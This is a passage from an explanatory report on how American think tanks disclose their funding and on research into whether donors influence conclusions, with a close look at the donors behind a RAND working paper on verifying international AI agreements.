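The bill would reveal little about think tanks' funding. Every larger nonprofit would report one total for its foreign contributions, with separate figures only for countries of concern, which Independent Sector's *House Committee Advances Nonprofit Bills in Partisan Markup* lists as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Gifts to the Atlantic Council from the UAE, the United Kingdom and a private citizen in Canada would all go into the same total. Payment for a commissioned study might not count at all, since it is not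 normally a contribution. The House Ways and Means Committee was mainly concerned with elections. Its *H.R. 9772, Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026) says nobody can tell whether foreigners fund nonprofits that then give to political committees.

A bipartisan Senate bill, the PAID OFF Act, would narrow FARA's exemptions, but only for agents of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It passed the Foreign Relations Committee in June 2026, according to Senator John Cornyn's office (*Cornyn, Colleagues' Bill to Prevent Foreign Adversaries from Influencing U.S. Policy*, 2026). Like the House bill, it focuses on adversaries, but the governments that visibly fund think tanks are mostly allies and Gulf monarchies.

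Officials can also ask for disclosure without requiring it. In 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, asked think tanks that wanted to deal with the State Department to disclose their foreign government funding prominently on their websites. The Biden administration dropped the request in 2023 without explanation, according to the Quincy Institute.

### Witnesses before Congress

The House asks outside witnesses to fill in a "Truth in Testimony" form, which covers federal grants and contracts and foreign government money connected with the subject of the hearing. The form mostly doesn't cover philanthropic and corporate gifts, although some witnesses list them anyway, as Bryan Clark of Hudson did when he testified about drones. Many witnesses ignore the form, and others avoid its questions about their employer by testifying in a personal capacity.

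Senate committees require no such disclosure, according to the Quincy Institute. Some of the most prominent think tank testimony on AI has been to the Senate. When RAND's Jeff Alstott testified there on existential risk in 2023, he did not have to file a form disclosing that Open Philanthropy was funding RAND's work on the subject.

Better disclosure forms would not help much if the witness's employer keeps its donors secret. Of the think tank witnesses who appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024, 34% came from organizations that name no donors, including 11 from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Analysts from the Washington Institute, which also names no donors, testified to the committee five times in one week, according to Responsible Statecraft.

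### University reports

Universities face a stricter rule on disclosing foreign funding than independent think tanks do. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities that receive federal student aid to report gifts and contracts totaling $250,000 or more a year from one foreign source. If the UAE gave $1 million for research on chip exports, Georgetown would have to report it but CNAS would not.

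Section 117 reveals little about CSET's funding. Georgetown files the reports, so a foreign gift to the center would count as a gift to the university. CSET's dominant funder is American, and the rule does not cover American donors, however large their gifts.

Enforcement has also been weak. Bastion Daily (2026), a minor news site, ranks Section 117 among the least enforced transparency rules in federal law. The DETERRENT Act would lower the reporting threshold to $50,000, but the Senate had not passed it by May 2026, when 26 organizations urged Congress to do so. In July a House committee advanced a different bill, which would move the reports to the State Department, according to AIP's *Less Bureaucracy, Better International Foreign Gift Transparency Act of 2026* (2026).

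### What think tanks publish by choice

Many think tanks publish a list of their donors, though the law doesn't require it. In January 2025 the Quincy Institute rated 50 leading American think tanks on these lists. It called nine fully transparent and 23 partially transparent, while the other 18 (36%) named no donors. When it expanded the group to 75, it found that 30 (40%) disclosed nothing. The increase could come entirely from the choice of new think tanks, so it doesn't show that secrecy is growing.

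On Think Tanks found in its annual survey that only 35% of North American think tanks disclose their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Quincy Institute found a higher rate, with 45 of the 75 think tanks it examined, or 60%, disclosing something. But the institute picked prominent organizations that work on foreign policy, while the survey covers think tanks of all kinds and relies on their own answers.

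Donor lists have gaps too. The 50 think tanks listed at least $14 million in anonymous contributions in 2023. Brookings received just under $4 million of that from nine donors, who must have been individuals or foundations because Brookings doesn't let companies or governments give anonymously. The Council on Foreign Relations puts every corporate member that pays $100,000 or more in one top category with no upper limit.

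Think tanks that don't disclose their donors often say, when asked, that their scholars are independent. The America First Policy Institute told Responsible Statecraft that it takes no money from companies, governments or foreign entities, but outsiders can't check whether this is true. The American Enterprise Institute names no donors, but the moderator at one of its events thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support.

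### How the Think Tank Funding Tracker works

Most of the totals that journalists quote for foreign and contractor funding of think tanks come from the Quincy Institute's tracker. Its staff collect donor lists and annual reports and record gifts from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. They count gifts from a company owned by a foreign government as gifts from that government. The contractors they track are the 100 largest defense companies by revenue plus nine others, including IBM and Palantir.

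The Think Tank Funding Tracker uses exact amounts where think tanks publish them and otherwise takes the bottom of the range, so a gift listed as $100,000 to $249,999 counts as $100,000. It also excludes gifts known only through reporters or leaks. The $20 million that the Middle East Institute secretly took from the UAE would therefore be missing unless the institute disclosed it. These choices make the totals hard to dispute as minimums but poor estimates of the real sums. They can also distort rankings, because a think tank that discloses its funding looks more dependent on the money being tracked than one that keeps it secret.

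Each think tank also gets up to five stars for its answers to these questions:

1. Does it publish a list of donors?
2. Is the list free of anonymous gifts of $10,000 or more?
3. Does it update the list every year?
4. Does it give exact amounts? A yes earns two stars.
5. If not, does it sort donors into at least four ranges?

A think tank needs only four stars to count as fully transparent, and it can get them without publishing any exact amounts. CNAS and CSIS both have four stars. None of the rating questions is about what the money was for, so a commissioned study like the UAE's would not affect a rating.

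The tracker is least useful for AI because it has no category for philanthropies, or for technology companies that aren't on its list of contractors. It therefore omits Open Philanthropy's $101.9 million for CSET, which is nearly three times the $34.7 million the tracker recorded from contractors to all 50 think tanks over five years.

The Quincy Institute chose the categories partly to serve its cause of military restraint, which it thinks contractors and many foreign governments have an interest in opposing. It started in 2019 with money from the foundations of George Soros, a liberal financier, and Charles Koch, a libertarian industrialist, who share its skepticism about American wars. Those foundations wouldn't appear in the tracker either. The institute publishes its donors and gave itself four stars, and its reports disclose that it employs their authors. Its bias affects which money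 it counts more than how accurately it counts, because readers can check the counts against the think tanks' own lists.

### One RAND paper and its ten donors

Funding statements on individual publications are often more informative than donor lists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper released in July, is a good example. It examines how rival countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement on large-scale AI. It describes six ways to do this, ranging from security features inside AI chips to whistleblower programs, and concludes that the technical ones need much more research.

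According to the funding statement, RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center "independently initiated" the work and paid for it with income from operations and philanthropic gifts. The statement lists ten organizations and people who made or recommended the gifts, and says donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

The ten names on the list may not be ten separate sources of money. Two of them, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, each publish a record of the same $6 million gift from August 2024, which Jason Matheny allocated to the center.

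Other gifts are harder to connect to the paper. Good Ventures gave RAND another $2.5 million in May 2025, two months before the paper came out. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists the same uses for this money as for the $10.5 million gift of October 2023, and the Technology and Security Policy Center is not among them. Tax returns give even less detail. Grantable shows a $5 million grant from Good Ventures to RAND in 2024 for "general support."

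| Donor in the statement | What is on record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $6 million for the center in August 2024 | The share spent on this paper |
| Jaan Tallinn | About $1 million for the center in 2025 | Whether it arrived before the paper was finished |
| Waking Up Foundation | $250,000 to RAND in 2024 | Whether all of it went to the center |
| Longview and Founders Pledge | Both direct other people's money | The original donors and the amounts |
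| Effektiv Spenden | A German platform that passes on donations | The original donors and the amount |
| Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, DALHAP Investments and Ergo Impact | Their names in the statement | The amounts and, for any that pass on money, the original donors |

American disclosure rules don't help much with the last two rows. A Swedish foundation, such as Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, doesn't normally list its grants on an American tax return, and a company such as DALHAP Investments has no public return. If the Foreign Funding Transparency Act became law, RAND would report their gifts and those of Tallinn, who is Estonian, as a single foreign total.

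In the paper, Baker and colleagues list research funding, including from philanthropists, among the field's needs. They cite $4.1 million in 2024 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Tallinn, and an expected $2 million to $10 million that Longview announced in 2025. So two of the paper's donors were already paying for the kind of research it recommends. The donors stood to make no money from it, and a careful reader can find the connection in the paper's references, but the funding statement doesn't mention it.

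Much remains unknown even after tracing every name:

- How much the paper cost, and how much of that each donor covered.
- Where the "income from operations" came from. Federal agencies supply most of RAND's revenue, so some of it may have begun as public money.
- What conditions the donors attached, apart from Open Philanthropy's, which left the spending to Matheny.
- Who paid the two authors who worked elsewhere, one at the University of Bristol and the other at a research institute devoted to AI verification.
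- Who proposed the topic, and whether anyone discussed it with a donor first.

"Independently initiated" means that no client ordered the paper, which partly answers the last question. But a center that depends on donors worried about catastrophic AI risk could choose this subject without any donor suggesting it. No law requires RAND to publish even as much as it did, and RAND probably has most of the missing facts in its files.

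## Does funding change what think tanks conclude?

Even a complete list of donors would not show whether their money had changed a think tank's conclusions. Suppose a chipmaker gives money to a think tank, which later publishes a report against chip export controls. The think tank may have adjusted the report to keep the money, or the company may have picked the think tank because its analyst already opposed the controls. It is also possible that the company paid only for briefings on something else, and that it and the analyst both believe controls hurt American industry.

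These explanations differ in what would have happened without the donation. An analyst under pressure would have written a different report. An analyst the company selected would have held the same view, but might not have had the time or money to write about it. If the analyst and the company only shared a belief, the report would have been the same. Researchers therefore have to estimate what a think tank would have written without the money, because nobody can observe it.

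Money can change what analysts sincerely believe, so their sincerity does not rule out influence from funders. In Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*, the researcher Geoffrey Supran describes "reciprocity bias," in which people who receive gifts feel they should return the favor. Supran also warns that a conflict of interest does not necessarily imply bias.

### The Ukraine study

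*Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, a 2023 Quincy Institute paper, tested whether think tanks that take defense money dominated the debate about arming Ukraine. The institute started with 33 highly ranked American foreign policy think tanks and could identify donors to 27 of them. Of those, 21 had taken money from the Pentagon or its contractors.

The institute then searched The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from March 2022 to January 2023 for articles that mentioned these think tanks in connection with military support for Ukraine. It found 1,247 mentions, of which 1,064 (85%) were of think tanks with defense money and 147 (12%) were of think tanks without it. The rest were of think tanks that do not disclose their donors.

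The institute concluded that the newspapers were more than seven times as likely to cite a think tank with defense money as one without. But there were three and a half times as many think tanks with defense money. They averaged about 51 mentions each, about twice the average of 25 for the six without it. That lower average depends on Human Rights Watch, which had 118 of the six think tanks' 147 mentions. The other five averaged six. Journalists also had reasons unrelated to funding to call CSIS, which employs many military specialists, before the libertarian Cato Institute.

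The totals also depend on how the institute sorted the think tanks. It classified the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as defense-funded, although contractors supply less than 1% of Carnegie's budget. If Carnegie's 109 mentions were counted with the other group, the split would be 77% to 21%. The institute classified RAND as defense-funded because the Pentagon pays it, but RAND refuses money from companies whose main business is supplying the Pentagon.

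Quincy's staff also read samples of the think tanks' writing and comments to reporters. The Atlantic Council, CSIS, Hudson and others often called for more tanks, missiles or munitions. Carnegie wrote mostly about Russian politics and the economy, and Human Rights Watch about war crimes. These differences bear more directly on whether funding changes conclusions than the media counts do, but the organizations' missions could explain much of them. Human Rights Watch, for example, investigates abuses, so it would be unlikely to call for more weapons regardless of who funded it.

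The Quincy Institute says that it did not try to establish cause, and that its findings don't show any individual scholar changing position for money. Cause is hard to establish in the Heritage Foundation's case, for example. Its president was promising to confront "well-connected defense contractors" around the time Heritage stopped taking defense money. Giving up the money may have freed Heritage to criticize contractors. But many Republicans were then turning against aid to Ukraine, so Heritage may have given up the money because its views had already changed.

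The study gives stronger evidence about what readers were told. The institute found that none of the newspaper mentions it examined disclosed a think tank's defense funding. A widely cited CSIS study that recommended a "strategic munitions reserve," which would mean more business for arms makers, also did not name CSIS's defense donors. A CSIS spokesperson said general support had paid for the CSIS study, so it had no project funders to name.

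### Climate think tanks

Climate policy researchers have used computers to analyze far more text than the Quincy Institute could read. For *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2015), the Yale sociologist Justin Farrell examined 40,785 texts from 164 organizations that doubted mainstream climate science. The organizations with corporate funding came to write differently from those without it, increasingly describing climate change as a natural cycle and stressing the benefits of carbon dioxide, according to the World Economic Forum (2015).

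In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) studied conservative think tanks. They had people label about 87,000 paragraphs by the claim each made, and used these to train a model that sorted 4.6 million more. They compared each think tank's claims with the share of its money from ten well-connected conservative donors. For every 10 percentage points more from those donors, a think tank devoted about 4 points more of its claims to attacking climate scientists and activists, 2 points more to denying that warming is real, human-made or harmful, and 6 points fewer to arguing that climate policies won't work.

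All the think tanks in this comparison already opposed climate policy, so the study could link funding only to which arguments they made against it. The donors may have encouraged those arguments or looked for groups that already made them. Coan and colleagues also had usable funding data for only 14 of their 20 think tanks, and that data covered 2003 to 2010, while the texts ran from 1998 to 2020.

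A similar study could sort arguments for chip export controls by whether they concern China's military, American jobs or the dangers of advanced AI, and see which donors are associated with each argument. It would have to separate the effects of money from those of ideology. Kim and colleagues found that left-leaning think tanks cite one another roughly ten times as often as they cite right-leaning ones. If donors divide along the same lines, an effect of ideology could look like an effect of money.

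### Donations and comments to regulators

Economists have found better evidence by following the same donors and recipients over time. American agencies must usually invite public comments on proposed rules before making them final. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched the comments that companies and nonprofits sent from 2003 to 2016 with grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies.

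In a typical year, the chance that a given company and a given nonprofit had commented on the same rule was 0.175%. That chance was 76% higher if the company had donated to the nonprofit that year or the year before. This estimate compares each pair with itself in other years, so a lasting relationship between the two cannot explain the increase. The increase was 46% in the strictest version, which also accounts for years when either side was unusually active. Donations made the year after the comments had no such link, so companies did not seem to be rewarding nonprofits for past help.

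The nonprofits' comments also became slightly more like their donors'. Bertrand and colleagues scored how similar the wording was in each pair of comments. After a donation, the score rose by about 6% of a standard deviation compared with other comments by the same nonprofit and donor, enough to move a pair of comments from the middle of the ranking to about the 52nd percentile. The estimate is imprecise and falls short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

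Finally, the study looked at regulators. When a company's recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's explanation of its final decision was closer to that company's comment than to other companies' comments. The company seems to have gained at least some attention from the agency.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for these results. Under "comments-for-sale," nonprofits change what they tell regulators in exchange for money. Under "comments facilitation," companies find nonprofits that already agree with them on a rule and pay for them to speak. The researchers suspect that companies would struggle to pick their allies so precisely each time, but they cannot rule out the second explanation. It is a form of perspective filtering, which they argue can also do harm, because regulators who don't know about the donation will mistake a subsidized ally for an independent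 voice.

One of their examples looks more like a change of mind. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to a professional association of children's dentists, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear." Coca-Cola had attached no formal conditions to the gift.

These findings carry over fairly well to think tanks that depend on corporate money, because think tanks also sell the appearance of a neutral view. However, Bertrand and colleagues could trace only gifts from company foundations, and defense contractors often pay think tanks directly through memberships and sponsorships. Much corporate giving also has nothing to do with policy. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), by most of the same economists, estimated that about 6% of corporate charity was politically motivated.

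The method could be applied more directly to chip policy. The Commerce Department takes public comments on many export rules, so a researcher could check whether think tanks were more likely to comment, and to write comments resembling those of Nvidia or Anthropic, after receiving money from that company. So far there may be too few such gifts, and too few with known dates, for a reliable answer.

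### Energy centers and the problem of tone

University energy centers resemble think tanks more closely than most nonprofits do, since they publish policy reports, usually without academic peer review. Almond, Du and Papp studied 26 of these centers in the United States, Britain and Canada for *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (2022). They ran 1,168,194 sentences through VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a sentence sounds. Centers with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy such as wind and hydropower. These centers were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, a trade group that promotes it.

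The finding soon led to a dispute within Columbia University. Almond teaches at the school that houses the Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the centers with heavy fossil fuel funding. Jason Bordoff of the center and Geoffrey Heal, another Columbia professor, replied in *Comments on Almond et al* (2025) that VADER measures the mood of a sentence rather than its position on gas, so "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" counts as a very positive sentence about gas.

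Bordoff and Heal then asked ChatGPT to judge the attitude toward gas in 1,556 sentences from the Columbia center's reports. VADER had rated 68% of them positive, while ChatGPT rated 24% positive and 65% neutral. About a third of the "sentences" were fragments of tables, headings and footnotes. Bordoff and Heal also argued that the Columbia center writes about energy markets and Russian pipelines, while many of the comparison centers focus on climate change. They pointed out that the centers with less fossil fuel funding sounded more favorable toward oil, although most of the donors earn more from oil than from gas.

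The rebuttal seriously weakens the original result, but it comes from a center with an obvious interest in the answer. It also used ChatGPT to rescore only the Columbia center's sentences. The new scores show that VADER overstated how favorable the center was toward gas, but the gap between the two groups of centers might remain if every center's sentences were rescored the same way. Bordoff and Heal's *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* lists a September 2025 paper that again found no support for the claim that funding had influenced the Columbia center.

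A study of security think tanks would need to measure each report's position on policy rather than its tone, because a report that calls chip smuggling "alarming" sounds negative but probably favors stricter controls. It would also need to compare think tanks that work on similar topics, because one with a missile defense program will write more about missile defense than one without. In the original study, Almond and colleagues found that only 23% of the reports that the MIT, Columbia and Stanford centers published from 2009 to 2020 named their funders. This is the study's least disputed figure and may be the most relevant to security think tanks.

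### Drug trials

Medicine has by far the most evidence on whether funding affects conclusions. Since the 1990s, researchers have published hundreds of comparisons of industry-funded trials with others, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. They can make these comparisons because most trial reports declare who paid, and because trials of similar drugs measure similar things.

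Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by an organization that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 comparisons of manufacturer-sponsored and independent studies, covering more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50% of independent studies favored a drug, about 64% of sponsored ones would report favorable results and 67% would draw favorable conclusions. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

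The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. So the difference must come from something those checks miss. Companies may choose weak rival drugs for comparison or leave out awkward questions. They may also tend to fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would be a selection effect.

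*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a more recent study, found a similar pattern. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of trials with both industry and other funders.

Funding could have a larger or smaller effect in security research than in medicine. A drug company usually pays for the trial that tests its product, whereas a contractor's membership fee supports a whole think tank. Drug trials are therefore more like commissioned work, such as the UAE's drone study, than general support.

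A clinical trial has patients, a control group and an agreed outcome, which limit what researchers can conclude. Even so, Cochrane found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of independent studies. Analysts who write about whether export controls will slow China have no trial data to contradict them, so they may have more room to favor a funder.

### AI papers and attention

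Most research on company funding in AI is about technical papers. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used acknowledgments to identify the funders of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They found that the share of papers with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

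Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of papers with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another and to cite newer work.

Gnewuch and Ruas did not study whether companies changed anyone's conclusions. Companies may back the strongest teams, and their money buys computing power for ambitious experiments, so the papers they funded might have been better anyway. The finding suggests that researchers studying think tanks should track who gets heard as well as what people say. The Ukraine study tried to do this using newspaper mentions, but it could not tell whether funding had increased attention or followed it.

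### A before-and-after comparison

Researchers could compare a think tank's reports from the years before and after its first grant from a donor who favors a certain policy, and do the same for similar think tanks that did not get the money. This would separate the effect of funding from prior agreement with the donor better than comparing think tanks at a single point in time.

| | Reports backing the policy, before | After | Change |
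|---|---|---|---|
| Newly funded think tank | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Similar unfunded think tanks | 42% | 50% | +8 points |
| Estimated effect of the money | | | +7 points |

The newly funded think tank moved 15 points toward the policy. The others moved 8 points without the grant, perhaps because of events in China, so the researchers attribute only the 7-point difference to the money. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the newly funded think tank would also have moved 8 points without the grant.

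That assumption could easily fail if donors choose think tanks that are already moving toward their views. Suppose that a year before the grant, the think tank hired a director who liked the policy, and its share of supportive reports was already rising 7 points faster than the others'. The donor may have noticed and decided to help. In that case the grant would explain none of the 7 points. Researchers can look for this by checking whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, as Bertrand and colleagues did with companies and nonprofits. Even a good match can't rule out a change that happened at the same time as the grant.

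Small samples are just as serious a problem. If the newly funded think tank published 40 reports in each period, its supportive reports rose from 16 to 22. If its share of supportive reports had changed as much as the others' did, it would have published about 19 supportive reports, so the estimated effect is only about three reports. Even with 400 reports from the other think tanks in each period, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about −16 to +30 points. Researchers would need around 770 reports in each of the four groups to distinguish a 7-point effect from zero. No think tank publishes that many on one policy, so a study would have to combine many newly funded think tanks.

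The unfunded think tanks may also be a flawed comparison group, because they might have moved toward the donor's views in the hope of winning its money. If 3 of the 8 points they moved came from that hope, the donor's true effect on the funded think tank would be 10 points, not 7.

The method can also miss perspective filtering. Suppose a think tank already backs the policy in 90% of its reports and uses a grant to grow from 20 reports to 60. The share stays at 90%, so the estimated effect is zero, but officials have 36 more reports in favor of the policy. Researchers should therefore compare the number of reports on each side as well as the percentages.

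### What a test on AI policy would need

Nobody appears to have tested whether funding changes what think tanks conclude about AI policy. The documents that Kim and colleagues gathered would provide some of the data for such a test, but someone would have to add information on donors, newer reports and missing think tanks such as CSET.

Donation dates are the hardest data to get. Foundations publish theirs, but corporate donations mostly appear in undated lists. Testing the influence of donors linked to effective altruism is therefore much more feasible than testing the influence of Nvidia or Palantir, even though the companies have a clearer financial interest. The Quincy Institute wants Congress to make nonprofits that seek to influence policy name every corporate and government donor above $10,000. That would make corporate influence easier to test only if the disclosures included dates,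 and it would not cover individual donors.

The timing of the known grants also makes their effect hard to measure, because several came within a year of the October 2022 chip controls and the release of ChatGPT. Nearly every security think tank then started to write more about AI, but those that already employed AI specialists probably reacted fastest, and they were also the most likely to receive grants. A comparison around those dates would struggle to separate the effect of the grants from the effect of these events. With the April 2027 decision on G42, every think tank would at least face the same question at the same time.

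Most prominent security think tanks take money from somebody with an interest in AI, so few can serve as a comparison group. Researchers would have to compare think tanks that take different amounts and kinds of this money. Language models could help human readers score thousands of reports, but researchers should use models from several companies, since OpenAI and Google have their own interests in AI policy.

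Funders could produce better evidence than any outside researcher. Coefficient Giving and OpenAI have both chosen among competing proposals from policy organizations. Either could use a lottery to choose among proposals it ranked almost equally, then let independent researchers compare what the winners and losers published over the next three years. Because the winners would be chosen at random, prior agreement with the funder could not explain a difference between the groups. The lottery would not show how the hope of a future grant affects everyone who applies.

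### How much proof to ask for

People who won't act without proof that funding changes think tanks' conclusions may never get it, because think tanks and their donors hold most of the data. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) similarly warn that too high a standard of evidence for regulating AI can prevent governments from collecting the evidence they need. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research partly to delay regulation.

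Casper and colleagues also give an example from AI policy. Seventeen researchers wrote an article asking for strong evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and several startup founders, had ties to companies that such rules might affect, and the article did not list those ties. A later note said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the affiliations. Casper and colleagues do not show that the ties changed the article's argument, and many researchers without such ties hold the same view. They object that officials might have read the article differently had they known about the ties.

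Accusing a named analyst of changing a finding for a donor requires direct evidence, such as a draft with the donor's edits. An official deciding how far to trust a set of reports that mostly agree needs much less evidence, because funding can skew the set even when no one acts dishonestly. The studies of drug trials and public comments give that official good reason to ask who paid for the reports.

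Disclosure rules need the least evidence to justify, because they would supply the missing data and still let donors give. But the rules expose some donors to harassment and may lead readers to dismiss sound work because they dislike its funder.
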